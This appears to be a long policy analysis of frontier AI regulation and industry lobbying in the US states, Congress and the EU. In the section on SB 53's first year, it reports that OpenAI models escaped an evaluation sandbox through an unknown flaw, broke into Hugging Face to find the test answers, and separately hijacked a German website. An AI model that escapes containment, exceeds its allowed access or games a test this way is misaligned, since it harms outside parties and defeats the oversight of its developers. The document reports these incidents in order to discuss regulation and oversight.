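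In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order, which Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* identifies as EO 14365 and credits to David Sacks. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal money, including broadband funds, from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. The funding threat can work without a court ruling if it discourages a legislature from passing a bill. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* objects that the order challenged the will of voters in states as different as California and South Dakota.

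California's frontier AI law still took effect in January 2026. The administration had argued that even basic transparency rules would make the US lose its lead to China. Trahan considers that argument "debunked" because many of the top AI companies are still based in California. But the law has been in effect for less than a year and is fairly light, so her evidence is of little use in predicting the effects of stricter rules.

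The ten-year ban would have been a strong candidate for corrosive capture, because the public would have lost state protections without gaining federal ones. But it is unclear how far companies caused it, since this White House already disliked regulation. The industry's largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, cannot have caused the original ban because it launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote.

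### What Congress might offer in exchange

The White House released a national framework in March 2026 that again focused on preempting state AI laws, but by June the debate in Congress had shifted to which federal rules should replace them.

OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). One would expect this from a company that wants uniform rules and can live with the existing ones. The proposal would also stop states from tightening those rules as models become more capable.

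On 4 June Trahan and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main duties for frontier developers as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. OpenAI had published its proposal only the day before, so that document probably did not shape the draft, although the company may have made the same request in private.

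The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far to design a federal framework for frontier AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, disagreed. She said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the frontier part in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to committee on 23 July. According to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, the revision narrowed the preemption of state law. But Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the preemption no longer had an end date. The revised bill would therefore have protected companies from fewer state laws, but indefinitely. Neither change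 proves that a company got its way, because the sponsors were also hearing from researchers and advocacy groups.

The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains:

- Any developer that trains a model above a set amount of computing power must meet transparency and incident-reporting duties, even if it has no revenue.
- A large developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.
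- A very large developer, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion, must also retain a licensed organisation that assesses it continuously. About five companies qualify.

This structure weakens the bootleggers-and-Baptists objection to the bill, since the heaviest costs fall on the biggest companies.

Trahan began strengthening the bill after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

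| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's update, as described on 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits, with continuous assessment of the very largest developers | Independent evaluators embedded in the largest AI labs |
| Incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents | Developers report near misses too |
| Government powers | A mechanism to halt deployment, although developers make the first decision to release | Power to order specific corrections, or to pause a model when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately |

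For the states, the most important question is how the update affects their own laws. If its rules set only a federal minimum, California can keep or pass a stricter law, and companies will take on national duties without getting the uniform rules they wanted. That would be nearly the opposite of the bargain OpenAI proposed in June.

Trahan writes that the July requirements "once felt like the best we could hope for" in a Republican-controlled Congress. The first version may therefore have been limited more by the need for Republican votes than by lobbying on the bill itself. These explanations are hard to separate because companies also lobby the Republicans whose votes the sponsors needed.

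*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many other Democrats already considered the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because of preemption. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who shared that objection, described a bill to create a standard-setting federal agency and an "emergency switch" for shutting down models. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, but it does not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute replied that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got "serious about preemption". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

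### Lobbying and super PACs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026. These figures cover all the companies' lobbying, and Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it. Nvidia, for example, also has a large stake in export controls on its chips. The total is therefore weak evidence of how much the companies spent on preemption, or on which side.

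*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the election spending as a fight between factions of the AI industry. Most of the money came from two super PAC networks. This spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger oversight, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it launched with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They add that it supported overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard. That position went further than seeking uniform rules, and further than what OpenAI itself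 proposed in June.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

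Much of the money came from executives and investors rather than from AI companies themselves, though the companies are often said to have funded both sides. Some OpenAI employees gave to safety groups, while the company's president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

Final tallies change some of the figures that circulated during the campaign.

| Spending | Earlier figure | After the election |
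|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, all races | $28.4 million by mid-October | Probably a little over $30 million |
| Leading the Future, general election | $7.4 million by 26 October | About $10 million |
| Leading the Future, money left | $34 million in its October filings | Just over $20 million |
| All AI super PACs, House and Senate | $50.7 million in the primaries, by the two main networks | $79 million across 68 seats |

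The first post-election figure is an estimate that adds the late general-election spending to the mid-October total. The other post-election figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Those amounts are only about half of the money Leading the Future launched with. Some of the launch money may have been pledges that donors never paid, and a super PAC also has to pay staff and consultants. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, adds that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If that money paid for advertising or consultants, the public cannot easily see who ultimately received it.

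### The defeat of Alex Bores

The two networks put $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their primary spending, into the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* counts nine candidates in the race.

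Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who wanted to regulate its donors. Defeating one such candidate is supposed to frighten others. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

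Leading the Future's spending may have contributed to Bores's defeat, but the result alone doesn't prove it. Bores's supporters outspent the group by almost two to one, and a candidate in a field of nine can lose for many reasons unrelated to AI. Attack ads could still have hurt him more than supportive ads helped.

Even if Leading the Future did defeat Bores, it gained very little in policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

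The spending could still have been worthwhile if it scared legislators elsewhere, though that is difficult to observe because nobody announces a bill they decided not to write. The visible evidence suggests it did not scare them. Democrats published a series of proposals for strict AI laws in the months after the primary, and Trahan reports that state lawmakers are now asking how far they can go rather than whether to act.

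The donors seem to have lost confidence as well. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted giving any money. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results and what the money bought

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

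Leading the Future got involved in only one competitive general-election race, for the Senate in South Carolina, and its candidate lost. It backed the Republican, Darline Graham, whom her opponent Annie Andrews called "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money.

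Most of its other general-election money went to safe seats. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, earning goodwill and a high success rate to advertise. That rate is not evidence that the money changes elections. The goodwill may help the super PAC later, but it does not guarantee a friendly vote. One recipient, Representative Nathaniel Moran, got $200,000 from Leading the Future while co-sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act.

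Groups that favour regulation did better, though not everywhere. In Colorado, the Public First network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, who lost. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, who also lost. Leading the Future had supported Buckhout in her primary. But Public First had put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost the general election.

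These results are weak evidence of what voters think about preemption. Trahan points to exit polls in which voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But those measures mostly concern where companies may build, and a voter worried about electricity bills may have no opinion on federal audits. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not decide most votes. In such a large Democratic victory, many of the Republicans whom AI groups supported would have lost whatever those groups did.

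The industry's election spending has therefore not produced a federal law overriding the states, and the politicians it opposed have not visibly retreated. The spending may even have helped the industry's opponents by drawing attention to Bores's cause and bringing in rival donors. Private access has achieved more. The December 2025 order, the only preemption attempt to take effect, came from the White House, and Sacks could influence it without being elected.

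Congress may still pass some form of preemption, because Democrats will need Republican votes. Hashim expected them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will lead to light regulation. Hashim expects a stronger bill than the original FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. If he is right, companies will have to accept much stricter federal rules than those on offer in July 2026 to get even part of the uniformity they have asked for.

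## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

For now, the main binding safety rules for American frontier developers are state laws that Congress may override. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Each applies to large developers that offer models in the state, wherever they are based. A developer will probably use the same safety plan in every state, so the two laws affect the whole country.

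Both laws began as stricter bills. Each legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and each governor insisted on a law without the ban.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that both houses passed in August covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensively modified versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set out these main duties:

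1. Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan that included tests for critical harms, and be able to shut the model down promptly.
2. The developer could not release the model, or use it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
3. The developer had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

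The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

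In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to penalise developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, rather than enforce detailed precautions before any harm occurred. It also objected to a planned state agency for frontier models. Wiener made many but not all of the changes in August. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the agency was removed and that a statement of compliance replaced a certification under penalty of perjury. But the same revision brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and extended the ban on dangerous models to a company's internal use. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain.

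OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers out of California and that Congress should handle the subject. Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, objected to liability for what other people did with them. Elon Musk, however, supported the bill. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that it addressed "hypothetical" risks, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Opposition grew even as the bill became milder. The Senate passed an earlier version by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), but approved the final text by 30 to 9.

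Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting.

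### What remained in SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as good for innovation as well as safety. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of their models.

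| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 | Had companies opposed the part removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Scope stayed similar |
| Safety plan | Publish a redacted plan and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it | Yes, the duty of care |
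| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Yes |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement | Yes |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Unclear |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees | Unclear |
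| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeats | $1 million per violation | Yes |

Some of these losses came late. In July 2025, SB 53 still protected contractors who reported dangers and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It also still included independent audits starting in 2030, which lawmakers removed in September, in the last weeks of the session. The committee's September analysis states that they had changed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence from legislative staff of why a text changed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

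### Other explanations for the weaker law

Newsom said he vetoed the earlier bill because it covered only the most expensive models. That reason explains little about SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also concentrates on the largest models and the richest developers. SB 53 kept nearly the same scope but dropped most of the duties that companies disliked.

Concern for open models explains more. Academics and small developers who build on published weights feared that companies would stop publishing them. SB 1047 partly addressed this fear, since its shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. But the bill still required developers to take reasonable care over some modified versions, which is hard to do once other people have downloaded the model. That difficulty is a respectable reason to drop the duty of care, but not to drop audits, because an auditor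 can examine the developer of an open model as easily as the developer of a closed one.

After the veto, Newsom relied on an expert working group, which asked lawmakers in March 2025 to consider four measures. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists them as disclosure of risks, independent evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly a system for reporting harmful models to the government. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed in June. SB 53 adopted all but independent evaluation, so the group's advice helps explain what the law contains but not why it lacks that requirement.

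The group's leaders had industry connections. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, had founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. These connections should be disclosed, but the group endorsed the outside scrutiny that most companies opposed, which fits poorly with the idea that industry wrote the recommendations.

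The effect of Newsom's ambitions is harder to assess. Many people expect him to run for president in 2028, and in 2024 he had reason to avoid a fight with rich donors and with an industry that pays a lot of tax in California. By 2026 voters had become alarmed about AI, so the same ambition gave him reason to confront the industry. Because ambition can explain almost anything Newsom did, it is little help in judging whether lobbying changed a particular clause.

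Lobbying therefore explains the missing audits better than the missing duty of care. Even if lobbying did remove the audits, the public did not necessarily lose, because few auditors in 2025 could competently examine a frontier model and a bad audit might have given people false reassurance. But the dropped audit requirement would have given companies and auditors more than four years to prepare, which addresses much of this concern.

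### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept some of SB 1047's strongest features. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, told lawmakers that the bill was unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes for months, reportedly starting with a proposal to replace most of the text with that of California's law. She signed the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it in 2026.

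| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed at signing in December 2025 | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Exempts developers with high costs but little revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | What industry wanted |
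| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Unchanged, and stricter than California |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | What industry wanted |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Adds an office in the Department of Financial Services | Stricter |

The tenfold cut in fines and the loss of the ban both helped the industry, but Hochul's version still differs from California's law. Companies have only three days to report an incident in New York, and the new office gives the state staff who can develop expertise in frontier models. Department of Financial Services officials already supervise banks and insurers, so they have experience examining companies that know more than they do.

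Hochul also had reasons to follow California that did not depend on lobbying. Similar laws cost companies less to obey, and President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days before she signed the bill. A law like California's would at least not make New York the easiest target. She also faced re-election in 2026, although that gave her reasons to please both worried voters and wealthy donors. Uniformity explains the revenue threshold and the lower fine fairly well, because both match California's law, but it does not explain why the two states matched at the weaker level. That goes back to the negotiations in Sacramento.

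### SB 53's first year

The first public dispute over compliance arose within six weeks. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of the framework, which OpenAI had written. A law that holds companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to commit to less or to word their commitments vaguely.

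A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability. The models used a previously unknown flaw in the one service connected to the outside to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED.

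SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, a senior official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers some dangerous deception by models, but not during an evaluation, and OpenAI was running one. Even a reported incident might stay secret, because the Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

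Wiener, who wrote both bills and was running for Congress, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He had an interest in saying so, but the bill's text reasonably supports his claim. The vetoed bill's definition of a safety incident included both a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and it did not exclude evaluations. The definition also required that the incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could still have argued that the hack had not done so.

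SB 1047 is less likely to have prevented the hack. The ability to shut a model down is of little use until its developer knows it has escaped. Its reporting requirement would have mattered more for incidents that companies kept to themselves. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company had not disclosed it.

Audits might also have revealed more. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face hack, but only over an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards worked or how well it had responded. SB 1047 would have required an auditor to check compliance every year and write a report that the attorney general could demand, but the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor.

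In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier, by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI control company, warned that such rules could become a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The rules would have little effect on smaller rivals while the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but they would have more if lawmakers lowered that threshold. OpenAI had already begun paying for similar safeguards after the hack, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost a large competitor that had not.

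Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November. Bonta calls the company's practices a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices, which could cost far more than a $1 million fine. The California Office of the Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53, so a state can attempt a case like this without a special AI statute.

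### California's November 2026 proposals

The hacks changed Newsom's position. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He had also just signed two auditing laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

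The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describe the main ones:

- The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company failed to contain a dangerous model. SB 1047 would only have required companies to be able to shut a model down themselves.
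- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent monitors would check companies during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

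The proposals also address the monitors' dependence on the companies. California would license the monitors and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent enough. It might also assign monitors to companies, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers will keep working with them. Assignment by the state would relieve that pressure more directly than a rule about conflicts of interest, but the state would need enough qualified monitors.

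Cuéllar, speaking for Anthropic, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he will not have to defend the proposals against lobbying or carry them out. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

Lawmakers introduced the first bills on 7 December. The two main ones are AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, and SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker. Mowshowitz's commentary *RTFB* (2026) supports both, and describes AB 1 as an extension of SB 53 that still needs technical corrections. SB 27 goes much further. It would limit the share of computing power that developers may spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research, much as Amodei proposed in November. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the federal preemption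 draft could conflict with some of the new requirements. SB 27 would probably burden the leading developers more than anything in SB 1047, because it would restrict how they build their next models as well as which ones they release.

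## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The shutdown power that California's agencies proposed in November 2026 has a rough equivalent in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to make developers restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models, and to fine developers that break the EU's AI Act.

EU lawmaking gives companies an extra route of influence. The Commission drafts a law, but it passes only if the elected European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote, agree on the text. A company that fails to persuade officials in Brussels can ask its own government to argue its case in the Council. In 2023 France and Germany each had a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI, and both governments opposed binding rules for the kind of model these start-ups made.

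### What the Act requires of developers

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use. A system for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, while a model with no particular purpose was largely outside the law. ChatGPT's success showed the weakness of this approach. The same model could write poems and screen applicants, and an employer using it had no way to check how the developer had trained or tested it.

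The final Act of 2024 therefore also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Commission guidelines define these as models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

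| Duty | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and inform businesses that build on the model | Yes, except for most open-source models | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
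| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

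### The negotiations of 2023

OpenAI had begun lobbying before it released ChatGPT. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper, which TIME magazine published the following June, arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Lawmakers were then considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. As OpenAI had asked, the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not do so. But Parliament added a separate set of binding duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models.

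The most serious threat to those duties came from France, Germany and Italy, which circulated a paper in November 2023 proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish standard information about each model, and at first they would face no penalties for breaking the code. The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than models.

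Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had publicly argued much the same. Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, had just announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch and SAP. Both companies stood to gain if the heaviest duties fell on the businesses using their models.

Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, later became a shareholder in Mistral and one of its founding advisers. He helped to organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives criticised Parliament's text. He also sat on the French government's committee on generative AI, and so advised the government on an industry in which he had invested. According to the French magazine Capital, he had paid €176 for shares that were worth about €23 million on paper by December 2023. France's ethics authority had restricted his dealings with former colleagues,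 and there is no public finding that he broke those restrictions.

His role may not have been decisive, because the French government already wanted a national competitor to the American developers. Italy's position is also hard to explain by a single company's lobbying, since Italy had no developer comparable to Mistral. The three governments may have already believed that light rules would help European industry as a whole, and companies encouraged that belief.

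Negotiators reached a deal in December. It kept less of the November paper than the companies might have hoped.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Self-regulation | Binding, with fines |
| Risk management | Every foundation model | Left to a code of conduct | Only models with systemic risk |
| Role of codes | Minor | The main instrument | A voluntary way to show compliance |

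The final text most benefited developers below the threshold. When the deal was struck, the Commission thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were above it, so Mistral avoided the heaviest duties for the time being. But the threshold did not come from the three governments. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had been working on a two-tier system in October, and their November paper opposed it. Their resistance more plausibly explains why codes became so important to the final Act. Birhane and colleagues' count of capture mechanisms included news stories from this period, but it cannot separate these two effects.

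In February 2024, a few weeks before Parliament's final vote, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million. Some members of Parliament were angry because they had heard for months that strict rules would harm an independent European rival to the American companies. The investment was small and does not establish that French officials knew the two companies were in talks. But it shows why it is difficult to protect a national champion through a law's wording, since the champion can later sell part of itself to the companies it was meant to challenge.

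### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should test a model or decide that a risk is too high. The Code of Practice provides it. Thirteen independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organised the work.

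Developers had more access than other participants because they could attend dedicated workshops with the experts who drafted the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that other participants were mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for questions by clicking on an emoji. The Commission said developers had their own workshops because they were the ones who would have to follow the Code. That is a good reason to ask them whether a test is feasible, but a weaker reason to exclude outside researchers, who could have told the experts when a company was exaggerating the difficulty.

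The Code's chapter on safety and security changed substantially over four versions between November 2024 and July 2025. Early drafts would have required every covered developer to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this was "dangerous" and undemocratic. The final Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion in identifying them.

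Companies that wanted a narrower list benefited from this change. But some safety researchers also preferred to concentrate on the largest dangers, and tests for discrimination depend heavily on how a customer uses the model. Lobbying is therefore only one possible explanation for the change.

The Code's requirement for outside evaluation is better evidence that company access had limits. Large developers had objected to compulsory outside testing, but the final Code requires it before release, which California's SB 53 does not. The Code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important because there are few qualified evaluators, and a developer that makes little effort to find one may not succeed.

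The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting to the rest, especially the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

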